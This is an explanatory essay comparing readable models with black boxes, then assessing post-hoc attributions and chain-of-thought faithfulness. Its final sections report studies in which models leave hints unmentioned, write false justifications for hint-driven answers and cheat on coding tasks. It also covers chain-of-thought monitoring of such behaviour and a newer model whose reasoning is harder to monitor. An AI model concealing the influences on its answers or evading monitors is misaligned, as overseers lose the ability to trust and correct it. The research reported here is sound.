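The bank could avoid 49 more bad loans or lend to 210 more people who would repay. If the 1,000 were patients with a dangerous disease, the black box could find 49 more of them with no more false alarms. A gap that looks negligible in a benchmark can therefore matter a lot to the people affected.

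These numbers illustrate the size of the gap but don't predict what would happen in lending. None of the eight datasets concerned credit, and Rudin reports no gap on FICO's data. Real scores also may not follow bell curves, and two models with the same AUC can perform differently at the threshold a bank uses.

### Why noise favours simple models

Outcomes are noisy when people with identical records often have different futures. Suppose 60% of defendants with a certain age and criminal record are rearrested. A model that estimated this percentage exactly would predict rearrest for the whole group and be wrong 40% of the time. No model using the same information can be more accurate. A short rule that also predicts rearrest for this group is just as accurate, even if it can't distinguish a 60% risk from a 75% risk.

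Noise also makes complexity more costly. Statisticians divide a model's average squared error into three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias is the error a model makes because its form is too simple, and variance is the error it makes because it fits chance patterns in its training data. For a linear regression with p parameters and n training records, the variance is about σ²p/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise.

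Suppose a developer with 1,000 records replaces a model with 5 parameters by one with 105. The variance rises by a tenth of σ². If each outcome has a 60% chance of going one way, σ² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the bigger model has to reduce the squared bias by 0.024 to match the smaller model's accuracy. If that chance is 99%, the required reduction is about 0.001. More data also lowers it, to 0.00024 in the 60% case with 100,000 records.

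The argument fits recidivism well, because rearrest, like repayment, depends partly on later events that no record contains. The useful inputs are also few and already meaningful. This may be why, in Dressel and Farid's comparison, using seven inputs and a more flexible model didn't improve on using two inputs.

Reading scans is different because a tumour that a radiologist could diagnose is usually visible in the image. The image therefore contains most of the information needed, but each pixel means little on its own, so a model has to combine thousands of them in complicated ways. Noise depends on the question as well as the data. Predicting whether someone with a clear scan will develop cancer in five years is much noisier than finding a tumour that is already there, so a simple model has a better chance of matching a complex model's accuracy.

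Older evidence suggests that simple models are often nearly as accurate as complex ones on tabular data in general. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. For example, if guessing is wrong in 45% of cases and a complex model is wrong in 35%, a simple model with 90% of that improvement is wrong in 36%.

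### Images

Readable models for images keep a neural network but route its conclusions through a stage that people can check. Rudin says the prototype networks her group built, which compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, are "approximately as accurate" as the networks they started from. In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, published accuracy figures for 200 bird species. Across six network designs, the prototype version ranged from about 3 percentage points more accurate than the original to 3.5 points less accurate.

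A concept-bottleneck model first estimates features that people have names for, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly detected a bone spur can correct that estimate and get a new prediction. When Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested the idea in 2020, their most accurate version identified 80.1% of birds correctly, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. In grading arthritis on knee x-rays, a concept-bottleneck model made slightly smaller errors than an ordinary network.

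The 80.1% came from training both stages together, which lets the first stage adjust its estimates to help the second. Later researchers found that such estimates can carry hidden information about the answer, so a score labelled "wing colour" may reflect more than wing colour. When Koh and colleagues trained the stages separately, accuracy on birds fell to about 76%. On the knee x-rays, separate training still did about as well as the ordinary network, probably because doctors already grade arthritis using the features the model had to estimate.

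A concept-bottleneck model therefore loses little accuracy when people can name most of what matters in an image. It also needs people to label those features in the training images. The first stage, which detects the features, is still a black box, so a doctor can check that the model detected a bone spur but not how.

### Language models

Nobody has a readable substitute for a large language model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the most direct attempt in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest parameters to zero. In the sparsest models, about one in a thousand parameters were nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to follow.

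To test whether this helped, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks and, for each task, deleted as much of each model as they could without spoiling its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another records its type. A later part of the model then copies the type from that mark.

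Another circuit counts how deeply one list sits inside another by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did make mistakes on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability, which nobody could read, made them too, so reading the sparse model had also revealed a weakness in those models.

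Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, and hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Even a sparse model at that level would take people a lot of work to understand, since each of three simple circuits took a researcher roughly a day.

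A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can understand a substantial fraction of the remaining parameters individually, which is not true of ordinary models. This strengthens the claim that sparse models are readable, but it doesn't make them more efficient. For tasks that need a capable language model, readability currently requires a far greater sacrifice than it does for judging loans or predicting rearrests.

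### Disputes over fair comparison

Rudin thinks published comparisons exaggerate the differences between methods. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, which encourages researchers to leave out strong rivals, choose favourable datasets and spend more time tuning their own method. She says changing one method's settings often affects accuracy more than switching to another method. She also asks whether it is fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree program with a 2018 neural network and conclude that readable models are less accurate.

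The same incentives affect people who invent readable models. *GAMI-Net* (2020), which introduces a readable kind of neural network, compares it with an ordinary one fixed at two layers of 40 and 20 units. A larger or better-tuned network might have been more accurate. The paper also left most settings of the explainable boosting machine, another readable model, at their defaults, so it may have understated that model's accuracy too.

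In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn that comparisons in papers introducing a new model can favour that model. They compared 16 existing readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and the measurable properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which would do best. So a hospital that finds one readable method less accurate than a black box has not shown that readable models in general are less accurate. Trying several methods takes time, and those that search for very compact models were much slower to train.

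Supporters of black boxes can also object that people have done much of the difficult work before the simple model starts. The column "number of previous convictions" exists because somebody decided what to count. The seizure score needs only six items because a neurologist has already reduced a long recording to a few named patterns. A network that learned from the raw recording might find something neurologists don't look for. Rudin limits her main claim to data with meaningful features, so she largely accepts this point.

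She replies that comparing methods on a fixed table can be unfair to readable models too. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' accuracy differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Accuracy improved much more when the researchers used readable models to find errors in the records and then reprocessed the data. The most accurate models they ended up with were simple. A benchmark on fixed data doesn't measure this advantage, although a team could also use a readable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result.

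### A test for one bank

A bank could settle the question for its own loans by giving two teams the same raw records, budget and deadline. One team could build any kind of model, including a tabular foundation model. The other would have to build a readable model, and the bank would decide in advance what counts as readable, for example that a loan officer can work out a new applicant's score by hand. Both teams could create their own inputs and correct the data, but they would have to pay for any expert help from their budgets.

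An outside party would hold the test cases. These should come from a later year and partly from another region, so that neither model benefits from patterns that don't last, and should include a small random sample of people the bank would normally refuse. Before seeing any results, the bank and its regulator would agree on a threshold and on how many extra mistakes they would accept for a readable model.

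The test also has to be large enough. Suppose the black box really catches 49 more of every 1,000 defaulters, and the two models classify 15% of defaulters differently. The test would need about 490 defaulters to have a good chance of detecting the difference, or 4,900 applicants if one in ten defaults. Some standard benchmarks are far too small for this. One of the eight datasets that Selbæk and Hammer used has only 270 patients.

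If the readable model stayed within the agreed margin, the bank could no longer defend its black box as more accurate. If it did not, the regulator would know how many more bad loans or wrongly refused applicants the readable model would produce at that bank, and could weigh them against the value of giving every applicant the exact reason for her score.

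## Do computed explanations report what the model did?

A bank that keeps its black-box model has to compute the reasons for refusing the applicant afterwards. Her Shapley values were 12.5 points for high debt and 22.5 for the missed payment, measured against someone who has neither problem. In this example, the bank uses Model A and another bank uses Model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
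| **Neither problem** | 10% | 10% |
| **High debt only** | 15% | 22.5% |
| **Missed payment only** | 25% | 32.5% |
| **Both problems** | 45% | 45% |

Model B always adds 12.5 points for high debt and 22.5 for a missed payment, so her Shapley values under Model B are also 12.5 and 22.5. Both banks refuse anyone whose risk is above 20%. Without the missed payment, Model A would put her risk at 15% and its bank would lend, but Model B would put it at 22.5% and its bank would refuse. She can't tell from her score and Shapley values whether her own bank would lend to her without the missed payment.

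Both banks did the arithmetic correctly. The applicant knows that her risk is 45% and that the reference person's is 10%, but all she can learn from the Shapley values is that the other two risks in the table differ by 10 points. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there would be more than a million possible applications and only 20 shares. Using a different reference person doesn't solve the problem. If half of all applicants have high debt and half, independently, have missed a payment, then measuring from the average applicant gives Model A the same shares as a model with risks of 2%, 19%, 29% and 45%.

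LIME does distinguish the two banks, since it gives 15 and 25 points for Model A but 12.5 and 22.5 for Model B. But with three or more inputs, LIME would also give identical explanations for some models that behave differently.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that pairs like Models A and B exist for a whole family of methods. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes of a model's output along a path from a reference case to the real one. A method belongs to the family if it meets two conditions. Its shares must add up to the difference between the person's output and the average output for a reference group. And when a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share must depend only on that input's effect.

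The trouble with these properties is easiest to see in a model with one input. Suppose a bank scores people on income alone, and an applicant scores 60 when the average is 50. Income's share has to be +10, whether earning slightly more would raise her score or lower it. If her score equalled the average, income's share would be zero, however strongly the model reacted to income. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that used Shapley values near zero as evidence that some eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion may be correct, but the values alone are not enough to establish it.

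The theorem covers any rule for drawing conclusions from the shares, such as "if the share is positive, a higher income will raise the score". If a rule is guaranteed to be right at least 90% of the time when a higher income raises the score, it can't be guaranteed to be right more than 10% of the time when a higher income lowers the score. Someone who ignored the explanation and guessed "raises" nine times in ten would do equally well.

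The proof also requires that the reference group include people outside the range of changes the applicant is asking about, and that the bank's model come from a class flexible enough to behave one way near her and almost any way further off. Ordinary neural networks are that flexible. Linear models are not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

A guarantee has to hold for even the worst model in the class, so a theorem that rules one out doesn't show that a typical attribution misleads people. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and recorded the effect on the output. In nearly every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and at identifying the inputs to which the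 output was most sensitive. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

### How much an explanation rules out

Before their work on explanation cards, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked what an explanation reveals about a model in general. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* starts with all the models the bank might be using that would give the applicant her score. An explanation rules out some of them. They call it informative if the remaining models are less flexible, as a group, than the original set.

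They measure flexibility by how well a group of models can match random labels. Pick n people at random and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the model in the group whose outputs match those labels best. The average quality of the best match is the group's Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

F is the group of models, and the maximum is over every model f in it. Each xᵢ is a person, σᵢ is that person's random label, and E is the average over many random draws. If the remaining models match random labels as well as the original group did, the applicant has learned nothing substantial about how the bank treats anyone else.

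| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| **Slopes at one point** | any smooth function | the slopes are limited and change slowly |
| **SHAP** | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |
| **Counterfactual that holds at one point** | any smooth function, or a tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |
| **Counterfactual with proof that no smaller change would work** | – | the model is of any kind in this table |

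The proof in the last row matters a lot because it establishes how the bank treats everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual. Ordinary software stops searching once it finds a nearby change that would change the decision, so it doesn't supply this proof.

The SHAP result holds even for additive models, if their curves can jump up and down without limit. For such a model, SHAP correctly reports how far each curve lies above or below its average for this applicant. But if the age curve can jump anywhere, knowing its height at 43 doesn't help predict its height at 44. An explanation can therefore be exactly true of one person's score and still not be informative by Günther and colleagues' definition. They defend it by pointing out that the methods themselves work by probing the model on other cases. The definition suits an applicant who plans to change something and reapply, but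 it is less relevant if she only wants to know which fact lowered her score.

The proofs show whether an explanation contains any information, but not how much. They also don't establish how complicated the models trained by banks and hospitals are. Some accurate image classifiers, for example, are fairly smooth. The proofs concern inputs that vary continuously, where a single case is a vanishingly small part of the whole, whereas in Model A's table one counterfactual reveals a quarter of the model. A bank can also supply the missing information by disclosing the depth of its decision tree or stating how far its advice holds, as on the cards that Günther and colleagues later designed.

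### Randomised networks and conflicting explanations

Experiments had raised doubts before anyone proved these results. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of a trained image network with random numbers, one layer after another, and recomputed its saliency maps. If the maps showed what the network had learned, they should have changed completely. Maps based on simple slopes did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely did. A user could have taken a convincing outline of a bird as showing how the network recognised birds, even though the network gave nearly the same outline after most of its learned parameters had been randomised.

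Weili Nie and colleagues explained the result the same year by showing mathematically that guided backpropagation largely reconstructs the image, whatever the network decides. Many researchers now use randomisation as a basic check on new methods. In 2021, however, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that some of the original findings might be due to the choice of images and tasks rather than the methods. Passing the check is also weak evidence for a method, because a map can depend on a network's parameters and still mislead people about how the network uses them.

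In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied several popular explanation methods to the same predictions and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input raised or lowered the output. The data scientists they interviewed had encountered such conflicts in their own work and had no principled way to resolve them.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they don't all calculate the same thing. Tessa Han and colleagues showed later in 2022 that many methods approximate the same model over different neighbourhoods of inputs, which explains much of the disagreement. Each explanation may be correct by its own definition, but an applicant who receives only one doesn't know that another method would have given a different main reason. A dishonest provider can also manipulate explanations to make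 a biased model look harmless.

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explanation methods on artificial problems with known answers. According to their conference abstract, correlation between the inputs affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did, but the abstract gives no figures for this.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer reached a much more favourable conclusion in September 2026. They reasoned that if explanations describe how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from those explanations.

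For SHAP, they compute the shares for many training cases. They sort the cases by one input, such as age, divide them into 20 groups of about equal size, and average that input's share within each group. These averages form a curve, and they repeat the process for every input. To predict a new case, they read one number off each curve and add the numbers to a constant that sets the average. They don't adjust the curves to improve the fit, so a good prediction can't come from a program that fills in what the explanations left out.

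For example, suppose again that half of Model A's applicants have high debt and half, independently, have missed a payment. The shares for debt average +6.25 points among applicants with high debt and −6.25 among the rest. The shares for a missed payment average +11.25 among those who have missed one and −11.25 among the rest, and the constant is 23.75.

| | Model A | Rebuilt from everyone's Shapley values |
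|---|---|---|
| **Neither problem** | 10% | 6.25% |
| **High debt only** | 15% | 18.75% |
| **Missed payment only** | 25% | 28.75% |
| **Both problems** | 45% | 41.25% |

The rebuilt model is wrong by 3.75 points every time, but it accounts for 92% of the variation in Model A's risks. In all four cases, the bank would also make the same decision with it as with Model A.

Selbæk and Hammer used SHAP and LIME explanations to rebuild four kinds of black box across 13 real datasets. The models rebuilt from SHAP accounted for about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, and those rebuilt from LIME accounted for 54%. When the researchers shuffled the values within each curve, the rebuilt models did worse than always guessing the black box's average prediction, so the results depended on what the explanations contained.

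Selbæk and Hammer also checked how well the rebuilt models predicted real outcomes, such as whether a patient had diabetes. The models rebuilt from SHAP had an average AUC of 0.895, close to the additive model's 0.900 and the black boxes' 0.917. They think this counts against Rudin's advice to use a readable model. On their evidence, a hospital could keep the more accurate black box and still learn almost as much from its explanations as from an additive model.

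### Why the theorems and the study can both be right

The rebuilt version of Model A uses shares from applicants in all four groups. A refused applicant sees only her own shares, which fit Model B equally well. A regulator who collected thousands of explanations could therefore learn much more about a model than any single explanation reveals. The study also reports how well explanations do on average for models people actually trained, while the theorems concern what someone can be sure of without knowing which model the bank has.

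Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on real networks, and SHAP did badly there, so averages versus worst cases can't be the only difference between the two studies. Selbæk and Hammer tried to predict the model's output for other real people, whose inputs tend to vary together, while Bilodeau and colleagues tried to predict what would happen if one input changed and the rest stayed the same. If people with high incomes also tend to have long credit histories, a curve for income can predict scores well even when the model mostly uses credit history. The postcode explanation in the opening example predicted refusals for the same reason.

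One of the study's own checks suggests that this matters. Selbæk and Hammer made curves without any explanation method, by averaging the black box's predictions within each group, and let a program rescale all the curves to fit as well as possible. The SHAP curves then accounted for 82% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, compared with 78% for the curves made without explanations. SHAP improved the score, but most of that score can be reached without it.

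How much is lost also depends on the measure. The AUC fell by only 0.022, but the models rebuilt from SHAP missed about a fifth of the variation in what the black boxes predicted. This matters to the debate with Rudin because a sum of separate curves can't show combinations of inputs, the likely source of the black boxes' lead over the additive model. A bank that chose a black box because it handles combinations better would be giving its customers explanations that leave the combinations out. In Model A, the explanation would omit the extra risk for people who have both problems, which the refused applicant needs to know about.

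The researchers also left out one dataset because a model rebuilt from another kind of explanation had failed so badly that its results dominated the averages. They disclose this and acknowledge that the failure was evidence for their own warning about correlated inputs. The study is good evidence that explanations of tabular models usually reflect the models' broad patterns, but it gives a bank much less reason to rely on the explanation for any one applicant.

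### What explanations can answer

The results make more sense when sorted by what someone wants to know.

| Question | Can a post-hoc method answer it? |
|---|---|
| What would the model have done if this one fact were different? | Yes, exactly, by running the model on the altered application |
| Does the model ever use this fact? | Yes, if changing the fact changes an output. A few tests that change nothing don't prove that the model ignores it |
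| Which inputs matter most across many decisions? | Roughly, for tables of data, if someone pools many explanations |
| Will the advice still hold if other things change too? | Only with further tests around the advice, or knowledge of the model's form |
| Would a higher value of this input have helped me? | Not from a SHAP value alone |
| What steps led from the inputs to the output? | No, because the method doesn't examine them |

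The most reliable answers come from running the model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that post-hoc explanations can't support a real challenge to a decision, because someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model. This objection is fair for attributions but not for counterfactuals, which the bank can check by running the model.

Direct tests become expensive when someone wants to know about a range of changes. Suppose a regulator wants to check whether a model reacts to a single input. She tries n random values of it and looks for a change in the output larger than some amount ε. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the model does react that strongly, her chance of noticing is

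1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

Here δ is the size of the range she tests, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five runs give her a 92% chance of noticing, and she will never raise a false alarm. If ten inputs can vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an x-ray, she needs about 20,000 runs for a chance of just over 90%. A computer can do that easily for one image, but the number of runs she needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. She also needs to know L, which the developer of a large network may not be able to tell her.

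### Testing a new method

Anyone who claims that a new explanation method is faithful should first say which question it answers. Suppose a company says its explanations show loan applicants whether a change would get them approved. An independent team could test this by listing several changes to each of 1,000 applications, including unusual ones. The team would predict the new decisions from the explanations alone, then run the model on the changed applications to see how many predictions were right.

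The team should compare the result with what it could achieve without the method. If the company's software runs the model 500 times to produce one explanation, the team should also try predicting the decisions from 500 ordinary runs. Bilodeau and colleagues found that this direct approach can beat many elaborate attribution methods once the question is precisely defined.

The test should also include pairs like Models A and B, which give an applicant the same score but would treat her differently after a change. If the company's explanations for both models are the same, they can't show how the change would affect her, however well they predict the average case. The team should then shuffle the explanations among the applicants and predict again. If its predictions are still as accurate, they didn't depend on the information about each person in the explanations.

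A good score on a standard measure of explanation quality can't replace such a test. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six measures, including their own, rated the intact versions better. Three did so at least 95% of the time on average. A measure called infidelity usually rated the intact explanation better than one with added noise, but rated it better than a shuffled one only 35% of the time. Two others, which reward explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, rated the damaged versions better about two-thirds of the time. A company could therefore improve its published score by making its explanations worse.

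Outsiders who can't run the model freely have a harder task. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor, or a group of customers pooling the decisions and explanations they received, who checks them for consistency. The number of cases needed can be enormous when the model has many inputs, because few customers are similar enough for their explanations to contradict each other. A regulator who wants to verify a bank's explanations would do better to demand the right to submit test applications, because a single one would show whether the missed payment was why the applicant was denied her loan.

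## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it decided?

Many large language models write a chain of thought before they answer. This gives users reasons for a particular answer without a separate explanation method, but the reasons may be incomplete. Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to read benefit claims and advise its caseworkers. The model recommends refusing one claim, writing that the claimant reports living alone, that her electricity use is typical of two people, and that she probably has a partner she hasn't declared. The caseworker gets these reasons in plain language and at almost no extra cost. However, the claimant's file also contains a note from a former caseworker who suspected her of fraud. The note doesn't appear in the model's reasoning, so the caseworker can't tell from that reasoning whether it affected the recommendation.

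### Working or commentary

A language model writes one token at a time, computing each from all the text before it, including its own earlier output. It can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so in a long calculation it may have to write down intermediate results and use them later, as people do on paper. Its answer then depends on the written reasoning, and a mistake in that reasoning is likely to make the answer wrong.

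However, the model can also draw on the claimant's file directly as it writes each token. The fraud note might have made a refusal almost certain before the model wrote a word. In that case, the sentences about electricity had little effect on the answer. The caseworker can't tell whether those sentences led to the refusal, because the model could have written the same ones either way.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers compared a model's written reasoning with the steps inside its network. They gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote out a calculation that ended in 4. When they traced the steps inside the network, they found that it had worked backwards from 4. It needed an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach that answer, so it wrote that a cosine was 0.8. In another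 case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and, when asked how, described carrying digits. Inside the network, it had relied partly on something closer to a memorised table of approximate sums.

### How researchers test the text

The simplest test is to plant a hint. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again after adding, for example, that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to the professor's option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

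Researchers can also alter the reasoning, by deleting steps, changing a number or replacing the whole text with three dots, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using the text.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask more generally whether information reaches the answer through the text or around it. They want the text to be sufficient to determine the answer, complete in covering whatever in the prompt affected the answer, and necessary, so that changing the text changes the answer. If P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer, a text is sufficient when H(A | C) is low and complete when

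I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

H(A | C) measures how uncertain a reader would be about the answer after reading only the text. I(P; A | C) measures how much that uncertainty would fall if she also read the prompt.

Suppose the model writes the same paragraph about electricity for 100 claimants and recommends refusing 70 of them. Of the 100, 50 have a fraud note on file, and the model recommends refusing 45 of these but only 25 of the others. Someone who has read only the paragraph has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the recommendation (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). Learning whether there was a note reduces this to 0.73 bits on average. The difference of 0.15 bits comes from the note, or from something in the file that tends to accompany it, and the paragraph doesn't show this influence.

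For a real network, the researchers estimate such quantities by blocking the answer's direct access to the prompt, or by measuring how sensitive the answer is to each token. These measures need care, because one measure of necessity ranked two models in the opposite order from what the researchers expected.

### The hint experiment of 2025

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave hints to two early reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek 39% (Exame, 2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

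These figures are out of date, and the rate varies widely between models. Jia and colleagues found that when a hint changed the model's answer to a difficult science question, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a small model derived from DeepSeek R1. Four other language models judged what counted as an acknowledgement.

### Influence without a mention

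Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that written reasoning can leave something out and still report real steps. They repeated the hint test on three small models, using as hints a professor's opinion, metadata that gave the answer, and black squares that marked it. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then applied other tests to the reasoning that the hint test had labeled unfaithful.

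Replacing the text with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases in many of their settings, and in 60% in one. The models had therefore been using some of the texts that failed the hint test. To find out whether the hint itself had acted through the text, the researchers swapped texts between the plain and hinted versions of each question. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

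effect through the text = p(plain question, hinted text) − p(plain question, plain text)

effect around the text = p(hinted question, plain text) − p(plain question, plain text)

"Hinted text" means reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose p is 10% with the plain question and plain text, 40% with the plain question and hinted text, and 30% with the hinted question and plain text. The hint then adds 30 points through the text and 20 points independently of it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an effect through the text for every small model and every set of questions, even though the texts did not acknowledge the hint. More of the influence generally bypassed the text when the hint was in the metadata, while more passed through the text when the hint was the black squares.

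They also had the models write many texts for each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that single texts are incomplete rather than false. But 16 texts would give about the same figure if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, and a caseworker normally reads only one. For the metadata and the black squares, extra texts from the small models hardly helped.

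The language model that checked whether the texts mentioned the hint was often wrong. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated their main checks on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. They show convincingly that a text can carry the hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint. But the caseworker still couldn't see that influence by reading the text. For example, the fraud note might have led the model to dwell on the electricity bill and skip the claimant's explanation that she has an old heater.

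### Harder tasks need more working

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct reasoning, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. They might change a 2 to a 7 in a sum, for example. They then counted how often the error led to a wrong answer. The table gives their results for Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters.

| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Error carried into the answer |
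|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exams in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers had changed numbers or operations in the school maths and inserted false statements elsewhere, so the type of error might explain part of the difference. They therefore changed numbers in some harder arithmetic too, and the errors reached the answer 64.5% of the time. A model from another family showed the same pattern. A model trained specifically to reason carried fewer errors into its answers.

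A model that recovers from one wrong number in its written reasoning may still have needed the right ones, just as a student who spots a misprint in her notes and works around it is still using the notes. Jia and Mu therefore go too far when they conclude that on easy tasks the text gives a monitor no signal, because the model ignores it.

They worry that on hard tasks, an error will spread before a monitor can intervene. The danger is smaller in a benefits office, where a caseworker can read the model's written reasoning before anyone acts on it. If she sees that the model misread a date halfway through a complicated claim, she has good reason to doubt its recommendation.

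### Which steps mattered

Even when a model uses its text, a reader may not be able to tell which parts it used. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by letting the model finish its reasoning many times from just before the step, and many times from just after it:

importance = share reaching the original answer after the step − share before it

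In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. One of these remarks was about the problem's setup in general and had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The other was about the coordinates of one point. It led the model to find a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed. A model trained for the task came close to that score only when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer. The study had language models read reasoning about mathematical problems, so it doesn't show how well caseworkers would do with benefit claims.

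A step can affect the answer even if its measured importance is low. Suppose the model adds up a claimant's monthly income. If researchers restart it just before the sum, it will almost always write the same sum again, so the step scores near zero even though the answer depends on it. The researchers also found that when they let a small model reason at length, the share of answers likely to be right from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began writing, but it may instead have been able to work them out reliably in writing.

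### The case against relying on it

Barez and colleagues call a text faithful if it identifies all the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how they led to it, even if it doesn't describe every internal computation. The trigonometry text is unfaithful because the hint drove the result. A text can also be unfaithful because it contains an error that the model silently corrects. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value, 13, when it adds up the sides. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

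They worry that researchers rely on such texts anyway. They had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and 21.7% treated the text as an account of the model's reasoning and relied on that for their method or safety claim. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did so.

Barez and colleagues argue that chain of thought is not enough without further checks, which is a weaker claim than their title makes. The evidence supports this thesis, and Zaman and Srivastava could accept it, since they don't claim that chain of thought is always faithful. The two groups still disagree, mainly about how much a failed hint test proves. Barez and colleagues also recommend that people keep using chain of thought to monitor models.

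### Reading the text to catch misbehaviour

A model's written reasoning may help people notice when the model is cheating, even when it doesn't reliably explain the model's decision. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a promising but fragile opportunity. About forty researchers signed the paper, including some from rival AI companies, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

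OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes the defenders' case with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In some, researchers changed something in the task and checked whether a monitor, usually another model, could identify from the reasoning why the behaviour had changed. In others, the monitor had to identify which of a few methods a model had used to solve a problem, or predict whether it had cheated on a coding task. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those given only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. One test of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, was an exception, with very poor results.

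OpenAI suggests that the text might be revealing because training favours reasoning that helps a model reach a good answer, and developers can avoid penalising what the model writes there. Training then puts little pressure on the model to make the text look respectable. The company also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. Monitors got more information from the reasoning before the replies than from the replies alone. If the caseworker asks the model whether the fraud note affected it and sees only the reply, she may therefore miss the more useful reasoning that came before it.

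A monitor can also do worse when it sees a model's reasoning. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse, so this is weak evidence about monitoring in general.

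Monitoring also serves a different purpose from explaining a refusal. A developer who finds cheating in a thousand texts out of a million has learned something valuable even if the texts don't reveal every case, but the claimant needs to know about the one text that concerns her.

### Why GPT-6 Astra shows less

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less revealing than that of earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that the decline held at most output lengths. OpenAI cautions in the model's system card that its concern rests largely on adversarial tests and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted by TNW, thought Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems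 "entirely in its head".
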